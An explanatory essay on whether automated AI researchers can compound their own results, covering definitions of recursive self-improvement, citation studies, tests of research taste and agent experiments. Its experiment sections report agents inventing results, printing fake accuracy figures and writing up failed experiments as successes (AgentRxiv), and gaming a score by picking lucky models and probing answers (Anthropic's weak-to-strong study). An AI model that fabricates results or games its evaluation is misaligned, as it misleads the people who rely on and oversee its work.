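# Whether automated human-level research can compound on its own results, and what limits it

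## What it means for research to compound

An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research projects with little or no human help. It is given a question or chooses one, designs the experiments or arguments, does the work and writes up the result. Several AI companies are trying to build one, and much of the interest is in what would happen after they succeed. Software is easy to copy, so a company that had one system as good as a competent professional could run thousands of copies around the clock, each starting from what the others had found. Progress might then lead to more progress, or the company might produce a great many ordinary papers and stall.

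*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, writes the manuscript and then reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. This is good evidence that a machine can complete the whole research cycle, but the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so passing review is weak evidence about the quality of the work.

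OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the difference is that the automated researcher could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

### Quality, speed and number

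Human-level research means results of the quality a competent professional produces, whatever their number, speed or cost. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the distinction with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. An automated researcher can produce work of ordinary human quality at a speed and in quantities far outside human experience.

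Published definitions tend not to separate the three. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects sixty years of such definitions. One, from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, describes AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour of the same quality. Another, from Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that does the job of the best human researcher, but 30 times faster and with 30 times more agents, so "superhuman" refers only to speed and number.

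Of the three, number is the weakest substitute for the others. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only slightly sooner than one would. Extra workers help when a task can be split into parts, but they spend some of their effort communicating. Human groups make up some of this loss because their members know different things. Identical copies of one model would need another source of variety.

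### Accumulation, compounding and acceleration

If a laboratory finishes 100 projects every year, its results accumulate. The total grows to 200 after two years and 300 after three, but the pace stays the same.

Research results compound when earlier results speed up later ones. If each year's findings make the laboratory 10 percent more productive, its yearly output runs 100, 110, 121, 133. This growth is exponential, so output becomes enormous over a few decades even though the growth rate stays at 10 percent. Compounding can also fade. If the growth rate halves each year, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, output runs 100, 110, 116, 118 and is nearly flat a few years later.

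Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition. It requires the growth rate itself to keep rising while outside inputs such as human labour and computing stay fixed. For example, a quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10, 20 and then 40 percent over three periods reaches 110, 132 and then about 185.

A feedback loop accelerates growth only if output more than doubles each time cumulative input doubles. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) shows this with simple arithmetic. In its example, 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. Those two units increase the input by 1 percent. If output doubles to 40 when input reaches 400, four units go back in, and growth is still 1 percent because the base has doubled too. If output instead quadruples to 80, eight units go back in and growth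 rises to 2 percent. If output quadruples again, to 320 at 800 units of input, growth rises to 4 percent.

Human population grew this way for a long time. By Forethought's figures, it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, 140 years from 800 million in 1760, and 40 years from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people farmed more land and also thought of better ways to farm. Forethought adds that any such period of growth eventually ends, as the system nears some physical limit and further inputs yield less and less.

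Economists measure this kind of response with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Suppose a laboratory hires 1 percent more researchers, buys no new computers, and gets 0.4 percent more results. The elasticity of results with respect to researchers is 0.4. If that figure held at every scale, doubling the staff would multiply results by about 1.3, and having 1,000 times the staff would multiply them by about 16. In Forethought's example, the elasticity of output with respect to cumulative input is 1 in the steady case and 2 in the accelerating one.

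The condition about outside inputs matters because, without it, almost any recent trend in AI looks like research compounding on its own results. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites estimates that the computing available to AI companies doubles every seven months and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight. Together these double "effective compute", the product of the two, roughly every 3.7 months. But people could produce similar exponential growth by buying more chips and hiring more staff, even if AI contributed nothing to AI research.

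### Two routes from result to input

The oldest way to build on a result is to use it directly. A proved lemma becomes a premise in the next proof, a cleaned dataset saves the next team a month, and working code goes into the next program. All of science relies on this, and automated researchers can do it in any field.

The other way research can compound is by improving the researcher. A finding about how to train or run AI models can make the next AI system more capable or cheaper to run, which benefits every project that system takes on, including those unrelated to the finding. Lermen sees this as the real break with the past, because computing has grown exponentially for a long time but human researchers do not become smarter or faster. That is slightly too strong, since people do get better tools and training, but the contrast is fair. Research that compounds this way is mostly research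 on AI itself and on the chips it needs. A new theorem in topology may help other topologists a great deal without improving the system that proved it.

AI research can produce systems that need less computing to run or systems that are more capable, and the two have different consequences. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Cunningham quotes, describe the first case, in which AI researchers on a fixed stock of computing find better algorithms, which free up computing to run more AI researchers, and so on. If a discovery halves the computing each agent needs, chips that ran 10,000 agents can run 20,000. The quality of each agent's work stays the same, so this is human-level research compounding in the strict sense. A discovery that makes the next system more capable may lift it out of the human range, and any limit that came from human-level ability then stops applying. Much depends on whether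 a large population of ordinary researchers could make that kind of discovery before it ran out of easier ones.

### How the human-level case came to matter

Early writers mostly skipped the human-level stage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) began with a machine that would far surpass even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. B. V. Bowden had objected on British television in 1962 that there is no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent, so nobody would have reason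 to stop at the ordinary one.

That reasoning treats the machine as a single expensive object, and Good considered a price of ten dollars per artificial neuron. Today, a company pays heavily to train a model once, but each additional copy costs only the computing it runs on. Ten thousand AI researchers of ordinary human ability can therefore be worth paying for, even if it would make no sense to build just one.

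*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of anything now existing. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. A large population of human-level automated researchers would be a candidate for the collective kind, but Bostrom doubted that such a collective could solve everything. Some problems have many interlocking parts and no independently checkable steps, so a loosely organised group cannot solve them piece by piece, "other than by first amplifying its own intelligence". In that exception, research again compounds by improving the researcher. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's view, each form could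 ultimately lead to the others, so all three could eventually reach the same results despite differing in what they can reach directly.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The company gave itself four years and committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. Jan Leike, who co-led the effort, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the plan was to train the human-level researcher and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. Good's process started with a machine better than any human, whereas OpenAI proposed to start with a roughly human-level one and make up the difference with computing power. The announcement covers the step from many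 such researchers to a solved problem in a single sentence, which says that OpenAI would use vast amounts of computing power to "scale our efforts".

### Competing meanings of recursive self-improvement

Most current discussion uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which has no settled meaning. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In a newsletter the same month, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), requires that gains in a system strengthen its capacity to produce later gains, and excludes repeated optimisation of the same thing.

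The term "recursive self-improvement" is often used more loosely. In late November 2026, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that Google DeepMind attributes recent gains in its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, with AI agents controlling part of the computing that goes into the next generation. Anthropic's definition would exclude this. Other writers prefer a scale. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), a group of 35 Chinese researchers has mapped five levels.

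The phrase covers two separate matters, how much people still do and whether the pace of progress changes. The newsletter Turing Post sensibly ranks three claims from weakest to strongest: that an AI has contributed to AI development, for example by writing a useful training script; that its contribution makes the next round more effective; and that this can continue without people directing it. But research can compound while people still direct it. Anthropic argues that its own evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if its model Claude never acquires good research taste (skill in choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve attention), because people could supply the direction while Claude does the rest. A system could also design its successors without any help, but with each improving less on the last until progress stops. Wen's definition is the closest of these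 to compounding, and Wen concludes that systems have improved how they produce later updates "in limited settings" but have not yet shown reliable acceleration.

### What AI agents can do in December 2026

Current agents don't fit a single level. OpenAI's "intern" can carry out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude matches or beats skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals.

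Unaided invention looks weaker still, at least in machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from a test in which agents try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covers only one technique, so the figure could change a lot. Still, it measures an automated researcher's ability more directly than counts of code or hours do.

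In parts of mathematics, by contrast, AI systems are plainly past the human level. In autumn 2026 they solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. "Human-level" is therefore best read as an assumption about the minimum ability that will be available in a field, not a forecast that AI will stop there. That assumption is already too low for mathematics and still slightly too high for choosing research directions in machine learning.

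## The argument that many ordinary results are enough

Weakness at choosing research directions might not matter much. If AI advances mostly through a long series of modest improvements, a company can do without machines of genius, so long as it has a great many competent ones and a few people to point them at the right problems. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make this case in their essay for Anthropic, as a reply to the objection that people still do the part of research that matters most. Their argument has three premises:

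1. Most progress in AI is incremental. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers enlarge a system that works, find out what fails at the new size and repair it.
2. AI can do this incremental work.
3. People can supply the direction. Choosing what to do is a single-digit percentage of the work, so researchers who do little else can each steer far more of it.

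Favaro and Clark conclude that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste.

There is good evidence that AI can do incremental work once someone has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. The average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison with people is more useful. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

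The argument that this leads to compounding is weaker. Suppose that choosing directions is 5 percent of the work and AI does the other 95 percent instantly. Each person can then steer 20 times as much research, which is a huge but one-time gain. For research to compound, the extra results would also have to speed up later research, a step that Favaro and Clark leave implicit.

A month earlier, Clark (2026) had made the point more cautiously in *Automating AI Research*, arguing that AI research is mostly like building with Lego and less like discovering general relativity. Fairly uncreative systems could therefore improve themselves, "albeit at a slower rate" than systems with novel insights. But by Clark's own description, much of this incremental work consists of running ever larger experiments with more data and computing. Those are outside inputs, so some of the past incremental progress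 would presumably have stopped if computing had stopped growing.

### The Ortega hypothesis

Sociologists have tested a version of the first premise on human science. According to the Ortega hypothesis, average scientists contribute substantially to progress because great discoveries rest on a mass of minor work. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre" (translation quoted in The Spectator, 1972). Ortega himself probably didn't believe the hypothesis. He thought geniuses create a framework within which commonplace people can do useful routine work. This is fairly close to Favaro and Clark's picture, in which Anthropic's researchers have the role Ortega gave to geniuses.

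*The Ortega Hypothesis* (Cole and Cole, 1972) tested the claim in physics by looking at whose work physicists cite. If minor work matters, physicists who make discoveries should cite it. Instead, a relatively small number of physicists had produced the work that later discoveries built on, and even minor papers disproportionately cited eminent scientists.

Nearly forty years later, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, using almost 870,000 papers from 2003 and nearly 10 million of their references. They reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis were true, the most cited papers and moderately cited papers would rely on moderately cited work to the same degree. Under the rival "Newton hypothesis", the most cited papers would rely more heavily on other highly cited papers. The results fit the Newton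 hypothesis in all four fields, strongly in the life and health sciences but much more weakly in the social sciences and the physical sciences, which here included computer science.

Authors might cite whatever is already famous. To check this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too recent for anyone to know how famous they would become, and found almost the same pattern.

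Citations are still a poor record of what researchers actually used. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, examined the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself and found errors that persisted from one reference list to the next, which is good evidence that authors were citing papers they had never looked at. Macroberts and Macroberts (1987), in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, had already argued that the case against the hypothesis might be an artefact of the data. Experimenters also depend on instruments and techniques that many people have refined, and they seldom cite those people.

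A more serious problem is that nobody has tested what happens without the ordinary work, which would settle the question. Even the most cited papers cite much middling research, and Bornmann and colleagues concede that those papers might not have been possible without it. The citation studies are therefore evidence that ordinary papers matter less than great ones, but only weak evidence against the idea that great papers depend on ordinary ones, and weaker still in computer science.

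### Breakthroughs and small improvements in AI

More direct evidence from AI itself poses a difficulty for Favaro and Clark's argument. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They trained small models, swapped one component at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more computing the older version needed. Most of the changes they tested had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

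The inventions studied explain a 3,360-fold gain when extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023. Replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, accounts for another 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. Gains that multiply are usually divided up using logarithms. On that measure, the two big changes make up 88 percent of the total, and the Transformer alone about 72 percent.

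Small improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got a 21.7-fold improvement when they multiplied together the separate gains they had measured in small models, but a 7.9-fold improvement when they put all the changes into one model. A company that counts its agents' successes one at a time could overestimate their combined effect in the same way.

These figures are very uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the results for larger models are extrapolated. The study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful agent. The total also excludes gains from better selection of training data, because estimates of those gains, at up to threefold, were too uncertain. Data selection is the sort of area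 where patient, ordinary work might have helped.

The Transformer's advantage also grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues directly compared two performance levels and found an advantage of about eightfold at the weaker one and 29-fold at the stronger one. Most of the breakthrough's value therefore appeared only after engineers had learned to train much larger models, which is the incremental work Favaro and Clark have in mind. Chinchilla scaling, too, was more a correction than a sudden insight. The earlier rule it corrected was wrong partly because it relied on experiments that were too small and on a miscount of the models' parameters.

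*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large training runs, but suggests this may be because researchers looked for methods that exploit growing computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, they might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If that is right, the historical record understates what ordinary research could achieve without more computing. This explanation is plausible but not yet established.

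Someone who thinks that new paradigms matter most can accept all of this and still say that the engineers needed a Transformer to scale up. Anthropic describes a possible future in which progress stalls because more computing and data do not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Getting past that obstacle would take a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. Anthropic considers this future unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off yet.

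Move 37 was a surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played against a human champion in 2016. Clark wrote in May 2026 that nothing more impressive had replaced it as the standard example of machine insight, and saw this as another mildly discouraging sign. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have largely made this point out of date, though none of them is a new way to build AI.

The best reply to the paradigm view is that a new paradigm depends on tools and tests that ordinary work supplies. Someone who invents a promising architecture needs fast training code, clean data, and well-tuned versions of the old architecture to compare it with. Without these, a good idea can easily look like a bad one. A large population of automated researchers could run each such test with fewer resources and run far more of them, which should shorten the wait between breakthroughs. But someone still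 has to propose the idea, and it isn't obvious that many ordinary researchers would.

### Whether number can replace quality

Automated researchers might have some excellent ideas by luck. Even a mediocre researcher will sometimes have one, given enough tries, and automated researchers can make many attempts. How much this helps depends on how the quality of their ideas varies.

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two thirds of ideas lie within one standard deviation of the average. According to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the expected quality of the best of *n* independent tries is roughly (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the average. That is about 3.2 for 1,000 tries and about 4.9 for 1,000,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected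 Maximum* puts the figure at only about 6.4 even for ten billion tries.

Excellent ideas become rare very quickly towards the end of the bell curve. The expected best of *n* tries is at most √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the average, and doubling that limit requires raising *n* to the fourth power, from a thousand tries to a trillion. Better researchers can get the same result with far fewer tries. If the average idea improved by one standard deviation, the best of 1,000 would be about as good as the best of 50,000 before.

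An idea's value can rise much faster than its quality, however. If each extra standard deviation of quality made an idea ten times as valuable, the best of a million ideas would typically be worth about 40 times the best of a thousand. That gain might well justify the extra attempts, although it is modest for a thousand times as many. If exceptional ideas are more common than the bell curve implies, the gain would be larger.

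*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) offers a more hopeful model, in which new ideas are combinations of existing ones. Every new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so 20 ingredients allow about a million and 40 allow about a trillion. The best recipe then improves with the square root of the number of ingredients, which is far faster than before. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe, even though recipe quality follows a bell curve. Ordinary results could feed this kind of compounding, since each modest finding is a new ingredient. But the number of ingredients has to keep growing exponentially, and someone has to find the best recipe among all the possible ones.

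That last condition applies to the simpler calculation too. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with the true quality of ideas, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is guesswork. With bell-shaped scores, the gain from picking the top idea shrinks in proportion to the correlation. The judge's favourite out of a million then lies about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, slightly below the true best of 100. With a correlation of 0, the favourite is an average idea, however many ideas the judge scored.

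Language models already run into this problem. The more attempts a model makes at a question, the higher the chance that at least one is right. But according to earlier findings summarised in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), when the answer is picked by majority vote or by a learned scoring model, accuracy stops improving well below that chance. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting fails because it returns the most common answer, so more attempts don't help when that answer is wrong. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that extra attempts make a good candidate more likely to appear but no easier to recognise.

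A reliable automatic check removes the difficulty of picking out the good results. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can find one correct proof among a million failed attempts. Making many attempts should therefore help most in mathematics and in some kinds of programming. In most other research, someone has to judge which ideas are promising before anyone knows how they turn out.

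### What tests of research taste have found

That judgement takes research taste, which a system can have in one part of its work and lack in another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing a problem from designing and interpreting experiments.

Anthropic has tested whether its models can choose the next step in an investigation. It used sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these it found a moment where the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 percent.

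Anthropic chose these moments because the person had gone wrong, so the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. In a second set of 127 moments, where the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If the best model also did that well on the second set, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if the person had gone wrong in over two thirds of them. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because the models were tested on the same moments. Even so, the judge was another Claude, and choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a problem.

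On well-defined problems, AI judgement already looks better than experts' judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human specialists the same eight machine-learning tasks. Participants only proposed experiments and interpreted results, while a fixed AI system wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half the computing, a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, all the tasks came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tried roughly halved, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

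They also checked how original the solutions were. None of the models' 540 submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, and the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of the experts' submissions, 72 percent combined known methods, 20 percent tuned an existing recipe and 8 percent modified a known component. This supports Favaro and Clark's first premise, at least for short projects with a fixed goal, where skilled people also make progress by putting familiar pieces together.

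Results are worse when the agents choose what to investigate. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven new papers on language processing and asked for small follow-up experiments, five at a time, ranked by promise. Other AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments, and a panel of AI auditors assessed them. The panel rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, which is a respectable yield. But the agents' top choices were not shown to be better than the experiments they had written down first. The agents also tended to propose similar experiments. For one paper, the four larger models, each working both alone and as a team, all started with the same experiment.

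Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, directly tested whether using more AI agents helps. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 percent as well as the papers matched one another. When the population of agents was made up to 17 times larger, the scores levelled off well below the human level.

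Experts who reviewed a sample of proposals without knowing who wrote them gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which is evidence against these being opportunities that people missed. The agents tested usually found the topics people were working on but fell short on the concrete approach, and adding more agents helped little. Stronger systems may do better, since the models tested included lightweight ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

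Favaro and Clark's argument allows for this kind of result, because it leaves people to choose the direction of research. The pace of research then depends on how much those people can read and judge, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

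## Experiments in which agents build on earlier agents' results

Tests of research taste mostly start each agent from the human literature. If automated research is to compound, agents also have to be able to start from one another's results, including the mediocre ones. Since 2025, several groups have built systems in which agents do this. The details differ, but the cycle is always roughly the same:

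1. An agent produces a result, such as a better way to prompt a model or a faster piece of training code.
2. It stores the result where later agents can find it, as a paper, a forum post or simply the improved code.
3. A later agent retrieves earlier results that bear on its own task.
4. It chooses which of them to extend. The obvious choice is the best one so far, though that isn't always right.
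5. It tests the extension. If the test goes well, there is a new result to store.

To show that agents benefit from earlier agents' results, an experiment has to compare agents that can see those results with agents that can't, using the same model and the same number of attempts. A rising score alone doesn't show this, because the best of 40 attempts will usually beat the best of 10 even if no agent reads earlier results. Effort has to be equal because sharing often comes with more agents and more computing, and either could raise the score by itself.

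If agents with access to earlier agents' results do better than agents without it, their results are compounding, but comparing final scores wouldn't show whether the effect faded during the run.

### Laboratories that share papers

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) made almost exactly this comparison in *AgentRxiv*. They built a server where automated laboratories, each a team of AI agents, upload their papers and search for earlier ones. The agents' task was to raise the score of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. They could change how they prompted the model and combined its answers, but not the model itself.

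Schmidgall and Moor had a laboratory of AI agents write 40 papers. Before each one, the agents read five of their own earlier papers and five from a public server of human research. The best score rose from 70.2 percent to 78.2 percent. When Schmidgall and Moor repeated the procedure with only the human papers available, the score levelled off between 73 and 74 percent after about 10 papers. More than half of the eight-point gain therefore seems to have depended on the agents' access to their own earlier papers.

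The standard error of a score on 500 problems is nearly two points. Reporting the best of 40 scores on the same problems probably exaggerates the gain in both conditions. But three further runs of a single laboratory averaged 77.4 percent, so the higher figure doesn't look like a fluke.

The winning method has the model reason along several paths and combines the answers according to the model's confidence in each. This is close to existing techniques, and Schmidgall and Moor describe the better discoveries as mostly variations on known algorithms. The method did also help on other tests. GPT-4o mini improved from 74.9 to 81.6 percent on medical exam questions and from 63.1 to 70.8 percent on a broad reasoning test. Across five models and four tests, the average relative improvement was 3.3 percent, and the average score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly.

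Three laboratories sharing papers reached 79.8 percent, 1.6 points more than the single laboratory. But they wrote 120 papers in total and cost about $280, about three times the single laboratory's $92.

The most serious problem was that the agents invented results. When code failed, the component that repaired it sometimes deleted the core of the method and left a placeholder. Some programs printed realistic accuracy figures without running an experiment. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that scoring draft papers made this worse, because the system kept the highest-scoring draft and papers that report better results probably score higher. Agents also planned experiments that the chosen model couldn't run, removed the part that failed, and wrote the paper as if it had worked.

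People therefore checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. The comparison is good evidence that agents can use earlier results, but no evidence that they could keep a library of such results reliable without help.

### Changes that accumulate in code

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a much simpler system called autoresearch. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks whether the result improved. It then keeps or discards the change and tries another. A person writes only the instructions. Results are stored in the training code itself rather than in papers the agent has to search, and each attempt starts from every change kept so far.

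Karpathy left the agent running for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. VentureBeat reports that on a larger model, the 20 changes together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is an 11 percent improvement on code that Karpathy had thought was already well tuned.

There are two reasons to believe the changes added up. First, the loop tests each change on top of those already kept, so two changes that do the same job should not both pass. This avoids the double counting that occurs when researchers measure improvements separately and multiply them. Second, a change that passed by luck on the small model would have no particular reason to help the larger one. But the 11 percent is for all 20 changes together, and a few of them could account for most of it.

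The saving is also modest compared with earlier ones on the same project. The leaderboard of *nanochat*, the training code that the agent was editing, shows that people had cut the same training time from 3.04 hours to 2.02 in the previous five weeks. Most of that came from switching to a better training dataset, which alone saved 27 percent, more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes combined.

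Autoresearch's gains accumulated, but it had no comparison run. Without one, we can't tell whether the kept changes made later ones easier to find, or whether a conventional program for tuning settings would have done as well. Two days was also too short to find out where the gains would stop.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which two agents, one based on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7, spent two weeks on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In the version they entered, contestants may change only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) and related settings, and the winner is whoever reaches a set standard in the fewest training steps. The agents kept notes and logs that later sessions could read, and they could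 see human contestants' methods.

After about 10,000 runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents were good at combining and tuning known methods, but when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the starting point. The agents also needed new human records to keep advancing. After people overtook them at one stage, they regained the lead with a combination that relied heavily on methods those people had just published.

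The agents were better at adding parts to a method than at removing them. When Prime Intellect had the Claude agent test its method with one part left out at a time, some parts proved harmful. Removing them and retuning saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record. An inherited method can therefore accumulate useless or harmful parts, even when each one looked like an improvement at the time.

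Human researchers also depend on outside ideas. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified by source the ideas behind 77 records in an older version of the contest, where the aim is to finish training in the least time. Together, the records cut training time 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026. Ideas taken directly from outside papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6. So even a community that shared all its code got most of its progress from outside ideas, although invention became more common in the later records.

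Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four involved a deep or newly invented idea. This is consistent with the apple-picking model of research, in which agents make the easy improvements but can't make the harder ones. METR points out that four records are too few to tell whether the model is right, since recent human records look much the same.

### Anthropic's team of alignment researchers

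Anthropic has run the most impressive experiment of this kind, on a problem from alignment research. People may eventually have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by training a strong model on the answers of a weaker one. They then measure how much of the strong model's ability comes through:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

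The "best possible score" is the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the best possible score is 80 percent and the student scores 75 percent, the student has recovered three quarters of the 20-point gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models and the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent, which Anthropic says took five further days and 800 cumulative hours of research, and cost about $18,000. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. They also had the researchers' implementations of the earlier methods, so they were building on human results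 too.

This is a remarkable result for a problem on which skilled people had made little progress, but the people and the agents didn't put in equal effort. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could check their score on the test data as often as they liked. Most importantly for the question of compounding, no team of agents worked without the forum. The experiment therefore shows that agents who share findings can do very well, but it can't show how much the sharing contributed.

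Some indirect evidence suggests that sharing findings mattered, or at least that the way agents retrieve them does. In preliminary trials during development, Wen and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. One let agents search a database by keyword. Another gave them a more flexible search tool, but they still typed in keywords. The third copied every finding into each agent's own workspace. This worked best, plausibly because agents could browse and come across useful results that they wouldn't have known to search for.

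Giving each agent a different starting direction also helped a great deal. Without this, the team soon converged on a few approaches.

The methods transferred unevenly. According to figures quoted by Clark in *Import AI 454* (2026), the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on judging maths solutions and 47 percent on judging computer code, which was still double the human result. A second method worked for maths but failed for code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

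Wen and colleagues also applied another of the agents' better methods, which had recovered 78 percent of the gap in the small models, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they failed to get a good enough signal from the larger model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its judgement. The method may also have depended on features that were missing from the new setting, since they say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which the agents found them.

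The agents also gamed the score. Some trained many versions of a model, picked the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this and found that fixing one trick led to others. A shared forum could spread such tricks as easily as real findings, since agents copy one another's cheating. The good results on maths and code make it unlikely that the best method was only a trick, which would have been hard to know without those extra tests.

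### Agents that rewrite themselves

In all of these experiments, the agents passed on papers, notes or code, but the agents stayed the same. In another line of work, agents rewrite their own code, so each generation inherits the previous generation's changes to the agent as well as its results.

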